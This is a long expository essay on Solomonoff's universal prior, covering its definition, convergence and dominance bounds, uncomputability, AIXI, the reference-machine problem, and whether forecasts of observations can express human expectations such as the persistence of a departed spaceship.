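# Can a Universal Prior over Observations Express What People Expect?

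## What is a universal prior, and what does it assign probabilities to?

A universal prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations before any evidence comes in. Most people expect to see daylight tomorrow morning, and many also expect that some galaxies are so remote that their light will never reach Earth. It is not obvious that a probability distribution over observations can express the second expectation.

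The best-known universal prior originated in Ray Solomonoff's 1964 paper "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits its rigorous form to Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who worked it out around 1970. The prior combines two old principles, keeping every explanation that fits the data and giving more credence to simpler ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that it can deal with any problem of inductive inference, and compare its place in inductive reasoning to that of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics, in deductive reasoning.

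### Strings, programs and the reference machine

The formalism starts with an agent that receives a stream of symbols, here bits, each of which is one observation. A photograph or a thermometer reading enters the stream as a run of bits under some fixed coding. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that this loses little, because one can rephrase most inductive problems, such as whether the next raven will be black, as questions about how a sequence continues. Their "future observations" include facts about the past that come to light later, so the colour of a dinosaur counts if somebody eventually finds the evidence. They consider predictions sufficient because the practical aim is to make good decisions, and only the predictions matter for that, not the models behind them. This argument depends on the assumption that nothing beyond the stream bears on what an agent should do.

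The probabilities come from computer programs. Solomonoff's construction uses a reference machine, which is a universal monotone Turing machine. A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output from left to right, and never erases a bit. The reference machine is universal because, for every other monotone machine, some finite code at the start of the input tape makes it process the rest of the tape exactly as that machine would.

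Now fill the input tape with coin flips. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, define M(x) as the probability that the output then begins with the string x. A given program of n bits turns up at the start of a random tape with probability 2^(−n), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes a program p only if p consists of exactly the bits that the machine has read when it writes the last bit of x. Otherwise, the sum would also include every copy of p with extra bits added to the end, since those copies print x too.

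For example, a toy machine might respond to only three codes. After reading 000, it prints 1s forever. After 0010, it alternates 1 and 0 forever, starting with 1. After 00110, it copies the rest of the input tape to the output. On any other input it prints nothing. A random tape starts with 000 one time in eight, so the hypothesis "all ones" has weight 1/8. By the same count, "alternate 1 and 0" has weight 1/16. The copying code turns up one time in 32, and the bits it copies are coin flips, so "fair coin" has weight 1/32. A sum over deterministic programs can therefore include random hypotheses. Troiani and Murfet call programs like the copying one "samplers". The opening bits describe a probability distribution, and the machine uses the bits after them as random numbers to draw from it.

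Grouping the programs by their opening code turns the sum into a weighted average. For the toy machine, M(x) is 1/8 of the probability that "all ones" gives to x, plus 1/16 of the probability under "alternate", plus 1/32 of the probability under "fair coin". For a universal machine the same regrouping gives a mixture

M(x) = the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all lower semicomputable distributions ν.

"Lower semicomputable" means that some algorithm can approximate the values of ν from below, though it may not indicate how close the approximation is. The regrouping depends on a correspondence between monotone machines and distributions of this type, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) set out in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. Strictly, these distributions are semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than one. The usual weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where the Kolmogorov complexity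 K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν. With those weights, the mixture agrees with M up to a constant factor. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, gets exact equality by setting the weight of ν to the probability that a random tape starts with a code for ν.

All these numbers depend on the reference machine. If a code of 100 bits makes machine A imitate machine B, then the prior built on A gives every string at least 2^(−100) times the probability that the prior built on B gives it. People often cite this bound as a reason not to worry about the choice of machine. Sterkenburg finds it less reassuring because, for any one string, the ratio between two such priors can be arbitrarily large or small, depending on the machines chosen.

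### From the prior to a prediction

A prediction is a conditional probability:

M(next bit | past) = M(past and next bit) / M(past).

This is ordinary Bayesian updating. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed bits. The forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by these new values.

Suppose the toy agent observes a 1. "All ones" and "alternate" both assigned that bit probability 1, so they keep their weights of 1/8 and 1/16. "Fair coin" assigned it one half, so its weight falls to 1/64. The weights are now in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1. The probabilities that the next bit is also a 1 are 1 under "all ones", 0 under "alternate", and one half under "fair coin". Their weighted average is (8 + 0 + 0.5)/13, or about 0.65. The direct formula gives the same answer, since M(11)/M(1) = (17/128)/(13/64) = 17/26.

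| Hypothesis | Weight at the start | After 1 | After 1, 1 | After 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Alternate 1 and 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Fair coin | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/128 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

One more bit, whether 0 or 1, resolves most of the uncertainty. The toy agent is brittle, though. If a 0 arrives after a hundred 1s, only the fair coin remains possible and the forecast drops to one half. The full prior also contains "a hundred ones and then zeros", "ones with an occasional error" and every other pattern a program can produce, each with a small weight, so some of its hypotheses always fit the data.

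### When the predictions come out right

Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires only that some computable probability measure μ generate the stream. This means that an algorithm can calculate the true probability of the next bit from the bits so far. M's probability for the next bit then approaches μ's as the past grows longer, except on a set of streams to which μ gives probability zero. If μ generates a fixed computable sequence, M's forecasts approach certainty in the right bit. If μ is a fair coin, they approach one half, which is the best possible forecast for a fair coin.

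The convergence proof starts from the fact that M(x) is at least w(μ) · μ(x) for every string x. This holds because M(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w(μ) · μ(x). M is then said to dominate μ, and Hutter, in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, calls this dominance the central ingredient of the proof. Lang gives the remaining steps. At each moment, the squared difference between M's forecast and the true one is on average no larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. These divergences add up to the divergence between μ and M over the whole string, which, by dominance, is at most −ln w(μ), whatever the string's length.

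So the total expected error over an endless stream is finite. For a source with weight 1/32, it is at most ln 32, or about 3.5. For a source with weight 2^(−1000), roughly one that takes a thousand bits to describe, the limit is about 693, so an agent that makes only a few hundred observations could predict every one of them wrongly.

The condition on the source is restrictive. Sterkenburg points out that calling the predictor truly universal means accepting something like a physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that nature itself is computable, which he finds hard to evaluate. The theorem also shows only that two forecasts of the next bit converge. It does not show that the programs that dominate the mixture resemble the process that produces the bits.

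### Why M is uncomputable, and why its probabilities can fall short of one

An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−length) to a running total whenever a program prints x. The total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). But a program that has run for a long time without printing anything may still print x, and no general method can decide whether it will, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. So there is no general way to tell how far the total is below M(x).

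Sterkenburg gives a short argument that any predictor with Solomonoff's guarantee must be uncomputable. The argument derives from an objection that the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence on which it never converges. At each step, we calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives no more than one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. The forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself. A forecast is a ratio of two values of M, and as the approximations to both values increase, their ratio can rise or fall, so not even a lower bound is available.

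M is also not strictly a probability distribution. In a proper distribution, M(x0) and M(x1) would add up to M(x), because the bit after x must be 0 or 1. But some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit. These programs contribute to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1), so the two can add up to less than M(x). Functions that allow this shortfall are called semimeasures. In the toy case, M(1) is 13/64 and M(0) is 1/64, which add up to 7/32. The missing 25/32 belongs to tapes on which the machine prints nothing.

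Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can separate the programs that compute proper distributions from those that do not, so any mixture that can be approximated must include both. Sterkenburg suggests defining the mixture over only the computable measures and giving up on approximating it. That mixture is a proper distribution and converges on the same computable sources. Since Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable anyway, he doubts that including semimeasures has any advantage.

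Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. Some read it as the chance that the stream ends, which for an agent would be the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this reading. They think it equally natural to read the missing probability as ignorance, so that M represents a family of distributions that allocate it in different ways. Solomonoff proposed rescaling the forecasts so that they add up to one, which in the toy case raises the probability of a first 1 from 13/64 to 13/14. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, and asks why, if the stream might end, we shouldn't encode its end in the stream like everything else.

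### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that plans with a prior of this type. At each step it chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe a computable environment as one that takes the agent's action as input and outputs a perception. AIXI weights each environment by 2^(−K), as before, and follows the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place this "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI assigns probabilities to percepts given actions, but not to the actions themselves.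 Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, try to remove this separation of agent and world by having the agent predict its own behaviour too. AIXI's goal is tied to the stream as closely as its beliefs are, because the reward is part of the percept. Wyeth and Hutter allow other goals in place of the reward sum, but each is still a function of the history of actions and percepts.

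### The events that have a probability

M(x) is the value M assigns to the set of all infinite streams that begin with the finite string x, called a cylinder set. Wyeth and Hutter stress that their semimeasures never assign values to finite strings themselves. Larger events are built by combining cylinder sets. "The tenth bit is 1" is the union of 512 of them, one for each ten-bit string that ends in 1. "A 0 arrives sooner or later" is a union of infinitely many, and "the share of 1s converges to one half" takes a more elaborate construction from cylinder sets. Because of the missing probability, the values on cylinder sets do not by themselves determine the values on these larger events. Wyeth and Hutter show that there is exactly one way to extend them if the missing probability is read as the chance that the stream stops. "The stream stops after x" then has a probability as well.

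M does not determine the weights of the hypotheses in the mixture, so those weights cannot be read as M's probabilities for different accounts of the world. Lang gives an example with three machines. One hypothesis is "all zeros", another is "all ones", and a third is "toss a coin once and repeat the result for ever". Giving each a weight of one third assigns every string the same probability as giving "all zeros" and "all ones" one half each and leaving out the third. The two mixtures therefore make the same forecasts after every possible past, even though "toss a coin once" has a weight of one third in the first and zero in the second.

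Lang answers the objection that nobody observes the whole universe by saying that a hypothesis simulates one observer's precise observations, so it describes both the universe and the observer's place in it. Only a program's output bits enter into M. If two programs simulate different universes but give the same probability to every string of observations, they are observationally equivalent, and both represent the same distribution ν in the mixture.

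M therefore assigns probabilities only to sets of streams that can be built from cylinder sets, and to the event that the stream stops if the shortfall is read as that event's probability. "This camera will record daylight at eight tomorrow" is such an event once someone has specified how the camera's images are encoded as bits. "There is a galaxy whose light will never arrive" is not, because the observation stream does not determine whether it is true.

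## Can a universal prior learn to predict as people do?

Most everyday expectations, unlike the one about the galaxy, concern things that people will observe, such as rain, the next card or a friend's reply. There is a good argument that a universal prior can eventually forecast these about as well as any person.

The argument comes from a mailing-list exchange. Wei Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, objected that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe without good reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied that the prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe, whatever the universe is like. A physicist who believes in uncomputable physics still reasons with a brain, and if a computer could carry out the same reasoning, one of the programs in the mixture makes the physicist's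 forecasts. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat the prior in a prediction game, even after coming to believe in uncomputable physics.

### The dominance bound

Let h be a predictor that forecasts the next bit, after any past bits, as a particular person would. Multiplying its successive forecasts gives the probability h(x) of a whole string x. For example, if h gives the first bit a probability of 0.8 and then the second bit 0.5, the pair has a probability of 0.4. This works for anyone whose forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to one at each step. The person's direct guess about a longer string may differ from this product, but the argument covers only the step-by-step forecasts.

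Suppose a code of k bits makes the reference machine imitate h. The dominance inequality from the convergence proof then applies, with a person in the place of the true source:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) · h(x) for every string x.

The inequality becomes a statement about forecasting once we score the forecasts by log-loss. For each bit, a predictor pays −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that arrived. It pays nothing if it was certain and right, one bit if it gave the outcome one half, and two bits if it gave one quarter. Because the forecasts multiply, the payments add, and h's total loss on x is −log₂ h(x). Taking logarithms of both sides of the inequality gives

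loss of M on x ≤ loss of h on x + k.

Sterkenburg proves the general version, in which a mixture's extra loss relative to any of its members is at most −log of that member's starting weight. Yudkowsky sketched the same proof in Dai's thread. The bound holds for every sequence x, including one from an uncomputable process or a hostile opponent, whereas the convergence theorem needed a computable source.

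Take k = 1,000, and suppose that h gives probability 0.9 to every bit that arrives, which costs it about 0.152 bits each time.

| Bits observed | Loss of h | Loss of M is at most | Loss of a predictor that always says one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76 | 1,076 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,520 | 2,520 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 152,003 | 153,003 | 1,000,000 |

After a million bits, M's loss is at most 0.7 per cent higher than the person's. After 500 bits, the bound is uninformative, since assigning probability one half to every bit would give a loss of only 500 bits. M may do much better than the bound at that stage, but only if some shorter program also fits the data.

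The bound limits log-loss, not the number of wrong guesses. Yudkowsky's example is an environment that always puts a tiger behind the door the predictor favours and a lady behind the other. M would then favour the wrong door every time. But M also contains the fair-coin hypothesis, which had a five-bit code on the toy machine. With that code, M could lose at most five bits more than a coin-flipper over the whole endless sequence. Its forecasts would have to approach one half, and each error would add barely more log-loss than a coin flip. Someone who always opened the right-hand door would probably still meet fewer tigers. Dai objected that some of the published proofs do count errors, and he then constructed betting games that a person wins against M.

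He also objected to the requirement that a program compute h's forecasts as numbers. A person can believe "the probability is 1/BB(100)", where BB(100) is the longest run of any halting program of size 100, and can sometimes decide how to bet without working out the number. A forecasting rule that refers to BB(n) for increasingly large n is easy to write down, but no program computes its forecasts, so the bound does not cover it. Yudkowsky's argument shows that M keeps up with anyone whose forecasts a program could produce, but leaves open whether that includes everything people mean when they state a probability.

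### Training a device on a person's anticipations

The argument came up again in the comments on Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), a post that describes the universal prior as likely to be wrong or incomplete. One commenter, apparently Vladimir Nesov, went further and suggested that a universal prior gives us a way to elicit the human concept of prediction, to the extent that we can train a device that uses the prior. He gave the same reason as Yudkowsky, that whatever concept people use is among the programs the prior weighs. He added that a concept recovered this way could deal only with observations, and that human expectation is probably more general.

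In the proposed training, the device makes forecasts, and a person rewards or punishes it according to how well each forecast matches what the person expects. Programs that compute the person's expectations predict these rewards correctly and gain weight in the mixture, while programs that predict the rewards badly lose weight. The commenter said explicitly that the device would then be learning how a person thinks rather than what will happen.

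Suppose that someone expects rain with probability 0.8 on every cloudy morning, but it rains on only half of them. If the device observes the weather, the person's rule loses about 1.32 bits per morning, against 1 bit for the fair-coin hypothesis. After a thousand cloudy mornings, the rule's weight relative to that hypothesis has fallen by a factor of about 2^322. M then forecasts rain with probability close to one half, and the person's rule, though still in the mixture, has almost no influence on the forecast. If the device instead observes the person's approval, it learns to answer 0.8.

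So Yudkowsky's argument and the elicitation claim concern different streams. On a stream of weather reports, M predicts nearly as well as the person or better, and it stops matching the person's opinions wherever they turn out to be wrong. M reproduces those opinions only if we put them into the stream. Having the human concept among the programs is not enough, because the mixture also contains the concepts of people who expect no rain at all.

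The bound supports the commenter's claim if the device receives the right stream. Suppose that questions reach the device as inputs, as actions reach the environments in AIXI, so that it has to forecast only the person's answers. Suppose also that the answers are yes or no, and that some program of k bits reproduces them exactly. That program gives every actual answer probability 1 and has no loss, so M's total loss over all the answers is at most k bits. M loses more than one bit whenever it gives the actual answer a probability below one half, so this happens fewer than k times. If k is 1,000, it happens fewer than 1,000 times, even over millions of questions.

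Rewards are a poorer signal than answers. If the person only scores the device's forecasts, the device has to infer from each score what the person would have said. It also learns to predict the scores the person actually gives. If someone scores carelessly late at night, the device learns to predict careless scores at that hour, and it cannot separate the human concept of prediction from the effects of fatigue, however many more scores it receives.

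### How far the agreement reaches

Nobody knows how large k is for a real person. The code has to include whatever the person uses to answer the questions, which may be decades of memories as well as a method of reasoning. Someone who answered a hundred yes-or-no questions a day for eighty years would answer about 2.9 million. If the shortest code for this person is longer than 2.9 million bits, or about 365 kilobytes, the bound on M's loss over that lifetime is no better than the loss from flipping a coin.

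The device could still learn something in that time, because the same bound applies to every cruder model of the person. If a model with a 5,000-bit code gets most of the answers right, M's loss is at most 5,000 bits more than that model's. M can therefore learn a person's more regular habits early and the subtler ones later. It also helps if the stream has already carried a lot of information about people, since any loss M has already incurred relative to h counts towards the k bits. The difficulty remains for the opinions that are hardest to describe, which may include the ones people care about most.

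New kinds of question pose a more serious difficulty. Imagine two programs that both reproduce a person's answers to every question about the weather. One is 1,000 bits long and also reproduces the person's answers to all other questions. The other is 300 bits long and answers yes to anything that is not about the weather. The shorter program starts with 2^700 times the weight of the longer one. A million questions about the weather would not change that ratio, because both programs would have reproduced every one of the person's answers.

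Now somebody asks the person about the outcome of a trial. Based on these two programs, M is practically certain that the person will say yes. If the person says no, that rules out the shorter program and M loses about 700 bits at once. Together with the roughly 300 bits it lost while learning the weather rule, that makes 1,000. The bound holds exactly, even though M gave the person's actual answer almost no probability. If the person never answers the question, M gets no data to correct its forecast.

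A supporter of the elicitation claim could reply that we should train the device on questions of every kind. This would help, since each new kind of question eliminates some of the programs that had matched the person by accident. But there will always be questions the person has not yet answered, and those are the ones people would want to ask the device. Its answers to them depend on which of the surviving programs are short. One worry, which Matolcsi (2026) credits to Paul Christiano and others in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, is that the prior is "malign" because some programs may contain civilisations that simulate a person making an important forecast in order to influence the forecast.

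Even perfect agreement would not identify the program that produces the person's forecasts. A simulation of the person's brain, a simulation of the whole town with the person in it, and a table of the person's past answers with a rule for extending it could all give the same answers for years. M's forecast is an average over all of them, and as Lang's example of the three coin-tossing machines showed, M does not even determine how much weight each has. Inspecting the programs might not help either. One commenter on Matolcsi's post doubts that people could understand any that predict well.

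How much the failure to isolate a program matters depends on what we think a concept is. If the human concept of prediction is only a pattern of answers to possible questions, then a device that matched the whole pattern would have captured the concept, however it worked inside. The failure would then be harmless, and the problem would be the unanswered questions. If the concept also includes reasons, such as why a person trusts one kind of evidence more than another, then a record of answers leaves out part of it unless the questions ask for reasons too.

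### Bigfoot and the choice of reference machine

The figures for k so far assume a particular reference machine. On another machine, the weather rule might need 2,000 bits and the complete person 500. The choice of machine, made before training begins, therefore partly determines which programs have the most weight after training, and so how the device answers a new question.

Matolcsi gives the example of a friend who assigns a 50 per cent probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room. Matolcsi wants grounds for calling this a mistake, and Solomonoff's prior seems to provide them. In an ordinary programming language, adding Bigfoot to the laws of physics takes extra code. If it takes 200 bits, the prior odds against Bigfoot are 2^200 to one. But there is also a contrived universal machine whose language has "Bigfoot is next door at this moment" as a basic instruction. On that machine,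 the hypotheses with and without Bigfoot can have codes of about the same length, and the prior then gives Bigfoot a probability of about 50 per cent.

The many rooms Matolcsi has entered without meeting Bigfoot do not change the odds between the two hypotheses. The hypotheses differ only about the next room, so those empty rooms were equally probable under both. The usual defence is that two universal machines differ by a constant factor and that their forecasts converge with enough evidence. Matolcsi answers that he does not have unlimited evidence and has to decide now whether to open the door.

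Sterkenburg shows that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in the mixture, and any computable set of positive weights will do. The convergence theorem applies only when a computable process generates the stream, and even then predictors built on different machines are guaranteed to converge only with probability one. For any two of these predictors, there are also sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

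### Neth's dilemma

The appeal to convergence has another weakness, which the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out in 2023 and Sterkenburg takes up. Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff's prior cannot combine two of their usual replies, because computable approximations to the prior need not converge. They answer the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that the differences disappear in the long run, and the complaint that nobody can compute the prior by saying that we can use computable approximations.

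The reason is Putnam's argument. For any computable approximation p, there is a computable sequence D on which p never gives the next bit a probability above one half. The probability that p gives to the first n bits of D is then at most 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. Let q be a computable predictor that puts half its weight on D and half on p. If the stream turns out to be D, q becomes almost certain of every next bit but p never does, so the two disagree for ever on the same evidence.

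Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior, if we choose a suitable universal machine and suitable limits on the computation. So q counts as one, even if it seems artificial. So does any person whose forecasts are computable, including the friend who expects Bigfoot.

A defender could reply that the agent really holds an uncomputable prior and uses the approximations only to estimate it. Neth doubts that a physical agent could hold such a prior, since whatever it represents and acts on appears to be computable. The dilemma damages the elicitation claim because that claim is about a device that somebody might train. Two teams could start from different machines and train their devices on the same person's answers, with no guarantee that the devices' predictions of what that person expects next would ever agree.

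### Building the machine from human concepts

If we have to choose a machine before we can define a universal prior, we could choose one that suits human beings. Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, considers priors that come from generating random descriptions in some language. We pick symbols at random until we pick an end-of-string symbol, and keep the result only if it describes exactly one situation. "All ravens are black" is short, so it gets a much higher probability than a list that gives a different colour for each raven.

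The ideal language for this purpose would have simple words for the most basic features of nature. But we do not know that language, and Pruss points out that much of science is a search for it. Scientific revolutions often succeed by introducing new terms that describe the world more simply. If the correct prior already required those terms, we would have to finish much of the inquiry before we could begin it. Yet we can't allow just any language, because in some languages only fairies have short descriptions, and anyone who started from one would expect fairies everywhere. Pruss therefore proposes a language that fits our nature as communicators.

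He gives two reasons for thinking that such a language would lead us towards the truth: human nature may require us to put some trust in human nature, and a good God who loves the truth may have created us. The first would explain why we rely on our own concepts without showing that they are reliable, and the second depends on a belief that many readers do not share. But to capture human expectation, the language only has to make the code for h short, whether or not it leads to the truth, and a language close to human thought might well do that.

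*Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* suggests where such a language might come from. People's minds contain features they need in daily life. A cook distinguishes a boning knife from a filleting knife, while most other people have only "kitchen knife". Features a person uses often are quick to recall, much as an efficient code gives its shortest symbols to the most frequent messages. To describe an unfamiliar situation, people have to combine rarer features and add qualifications. The post treats the description's length as roughly a program's length, so strange situations get a low prior probability and familiar ones a high one. The comparison is loose, and the post does not construct a reference machine from it.

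The comparison also shows how much such a machine would vary between people and over time. The post describes an imaginary music fan and prisoner who have different priors because they have learned to notice different things about people. If they changed places, each would want the other's outlook. The features a person notices also change over time, when enough unusual experiences make new ones worthwhile. A reference machine stays fixed, so its designer would have to decide whose concepts to use and from what date.

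A machine of this kind would make k small, and M would soon agree with the people the designer had modelled the machine on. But the designer would need to know beforehand which distinctions people draw and which come most easily to them, which is much of what the training was supposed to discover. The predictions would then depend more on the language than on the universal prior. The language would also carry over human weaknesses. Evolution has equipped people with concepts for dealing with other people, but according to the post these are unreliable outside social life, where Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism are a simpler explanation than Thor. In a language made of human social concepts, an angry god who throws lightning might have a shorter description than Maxwell's equations.

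## What do people expect that a forecast of observations cannot state?

The commenter who proposed the training thought something would be missing even if the device forecast a person's observations exactly as that person would. In a one-sentence afterthought to his comment on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, he objected that the recovered concept would be "limited to talk about observations", while human expectation is "probably more general than that". He thought that capturing human expectation would require a general logical language, or "a language of unknown expressive power" to do it faithfully.

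His "probably" applies only to the claim about people. He states the device's limit without hedging, and rightly, because M assigns probabilities only to sets of observation streams. But he gives no examples of expectations that go beyond observations, and the objection is hard to judge without them.

### Which expectations translate into forecasts

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, imagines a spaceship that leaves for a faraway supercluster at nearly the speed of light. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so by the time the crew has founded a colony, no message from it can ever reach Earth. Most people who accept current physics expect the ship to go on existing after contact ends, even though nobody who stays behind will ever make an observation that depends on whether it does.

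We could try to rewrite the claim as "if I had gone along, I would have seen the ship arrive". Before the launch, a prior that takes actions as inputs, as AIXI's does, assigns that a probability. But this is the probability for a voyage with the agent aboard. From a passenger's point of view, Earth crosses a horizon and the ship does not. Also, some programs make a ship vanish only if the agent is not aboard, and these agree with ordinary physics about everything a passenger would see. So the forecast for the passenger leaves open what happens to a ship that left without the agent.

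A forecast of observations also cannot state some claims about the past. *The Fabric of Real Things*, a later post, gives the example of a claim that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. Rathmanner and Hutter's "future observations" include the colour of a dinosaur if evidence turns up, but not the cake, because nobody will ever be able to test whether it existed. Whether a claim about the past can be stated as a forecast of observations therefore depends on which traces survive, but people understand the claim either way.

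M can express only part of what people expect about other minds. If my friend has a headache, M can forecast all the observable consequences, such as what she says and whether she takes an aspirin. Most people would say they also expect something about how she feels. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* gives the example of a black box that tortures a person for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. The box hides the victim's behaviour as well as the pain, so no forecast of observations can express the claim that the torture happened, but the commenter still considers the torture bad.

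M constrains beliefs about theoretical entities such as electrons more than beliefs about the ship, because theories about electrons imply many observations. A theory cannot be more probable than an observation it implies. If M gives a probability of 0.01 to a spectral line appearing where the theory predicts, anyone who shares that forecast and reasons consistently must give the theory a probability of at most 0.01. This is only an upper bound. M sets no lower bound, since a rival theory without electrons might imply the same line. "The ship persists" implies nothing new about what people on Earth will see, so its upper bound is one, which rules out no probability.

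A mathematical claim is different from a forecast of what a computer will print. The claim that the ten-thousandth digit of π is 7 suggests that a computer will print 7, and M can predict that. But a faulty computer could print 3 without changing the digit. Even a perfect record of printed examples would never settle whether there are infinitely many twin primes, because any such list is finite.

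### Two programs and one forecast

The ship is the clearest example of what M leaves out. Suppose a 100-bit program A simulates a universe in which the ship persists, and a 110-bit program B simulates the same universe with an extra law that deletes the ship once it can no longer affect the agent. Both programs produce the same distribution ν over observation strings.

A contributes 2^(−100) · ν(x) to M(x), and B contributes 2^(−110) · ν(x). The ratio between them is 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. It stays there for ever, since each new observation multiplies both terms by the same factor. Going by these two programs alone, we might say that the ship persists with probability 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. But M(x) includes only their sum:

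2^(−100) · ν(x) + 2^(−110) · ν(x) = 1,025 · 2^(−110) · ν(x).

If B were the 100-bit program and A the 110-bit one, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 that the ship vanishes. The sum would still be the same, so every forecast would be too.

No interpretation of M can recover the difference between A and B. An event for M is a set of infinite streams, so if "the ship persists" were an event E, the stream alone would determine whether the ship persists. But A and B can produce the same stream, with the ship intact in A and gone in B. If E contains that stream, it gives the wrong answer for B, and otherwise it gives the wrong answer for A.

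M can assign probabilities to claims that nobody could check. No finite number of observations could verify or refute "the stream contains infinitely many 0s", since whatever has been observed so far, the 0s might still stop or start again. It is still an event, because we can build it from cylinder sets: for every n, some bit after the nth is a 0. On the toy machine, "alternate" satisfies it, "fair coin" satisfies it with probability one, and "all ones" does not, so its probability is 1/16 + 1/32, or 3/32. "The ship is intact at noon tomorrow" has a much simpler logical form, but it has no probability because it is about the ship rather than the observations.

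### The positivist reply

A positivist would say that nothing is missing. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century held, roughly, that a statement about the world has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. By that standard, A and B are two descriptions of one hypothesis, and adding them together is correct. One commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* says that if he believed nothing existed outside his past and future light cones, he would expect the same experiences as Yudkowsky does, so he doesn't see the point of arguing about it. Rathmanner and Hutter's argument that only predictions matter for decisions is close to the positivist view.

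*The Fabric of Real Things* rejects the standard. It treats the claim that the ship survives as true but untestable, and the claim about the chocolate cake as false rather than meaningless. Most people would probably agree, though a convinced positivist would not.

M itself causes the positivist more trouble, because it gives probabilities to untestable claims, such as the one about infinitely many 0s. To defend M, the positivist has to replace "testable" with "about the agent's stream", and then needs a reason to single out that stream. The colonists have observations too, and they will see their ship every day. If their observations count, "the ship persists" is a claim about observations, though not about those that M forecasts for an agent on Earth. If their observations do not count, neither do those of the person in the black box.

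Positivism is also a view about how people ought to use words. Someone who helps pay for a colony ship still expects people to live on it. An account of the human concept has to include that expectation, even if positivists are right that it is confused.

### Müller's observer states

In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2018) develops a theory that applies to the colonists. He starts from observer states, which are binary strings that encode everything an observer currently observes, experiences and remembers, and he does not assume that there is a world. His one postulate is that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts future observations. The chance of passing from state x to state y is the conditional algorithmic probability of y given x. Müller means an objective chance, which holds whether or not anybody believes it.

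Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, calls these strings self states, and replaces the question of what is true in the world with the question of what you should expect to experience next. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen attacks the theory and Müller defends it. Their example of what your state leaves out is the detail of the craters on the far side of the Moon, unless you have seen a photograph.

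Müller derives the appearance of an external world by reversing the convergence theorem. If M, rescaled so that its forecasts add up to one, generates the stream in place of a computable world, then for any computable world with distribution μ over the observer's states, there is a chance of at least 2^(−K(μ)) that the observer's future will in the long run look as if that world had produced it. In the toy machine, the three hypotheses have weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so an observer whose experience followed that machine would have a four in seven chance of seeing 1s for ever, as if a very simple law governed everything.

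This does not restore the difference between the two ships. K(μ) depends only on the observer's distribution, which is the same in the worlds of A and B. If A is the shortest program for that distribution, the theorem's bound is 2^(−100) in both worlds, even though B is ten bits longer.

Müller accepts this sort of result elsewhere. In some cosmological models, random fluctuations produce vastly more brains with false memories, called Boltzmann brains, than evolution produces real ones. Müller rejects the question of which kind you are, because all of these brains realise your state. He compares it to asking whether the number five is really the fingers of your left hand or your right. You can still ask whether your next experiences will be typical of an ordinary life. He argues that they will, however many Boltzmann brains there are, because an orderly continuation of your state is much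 easier to compress than a sudden burst of radiation.

The theory provides more for other observers than positivism usually does. Your friend has a state of her own, and the same formula gives the chances of what she will experience. Your emergent world also gives chances for what you will see her experience. McQueen and Müller report a theorem that these two sets of chances converge as her state grows. They are close when the complexity of her state greatly exceeds the length of the shortest program that simulates her behaviour in your world. So if you are almost certain to see her watch tomorrow's sunrise, she is almost certain to see it herself. Müller allows for exceptions, which he calls probabilistic zombies.

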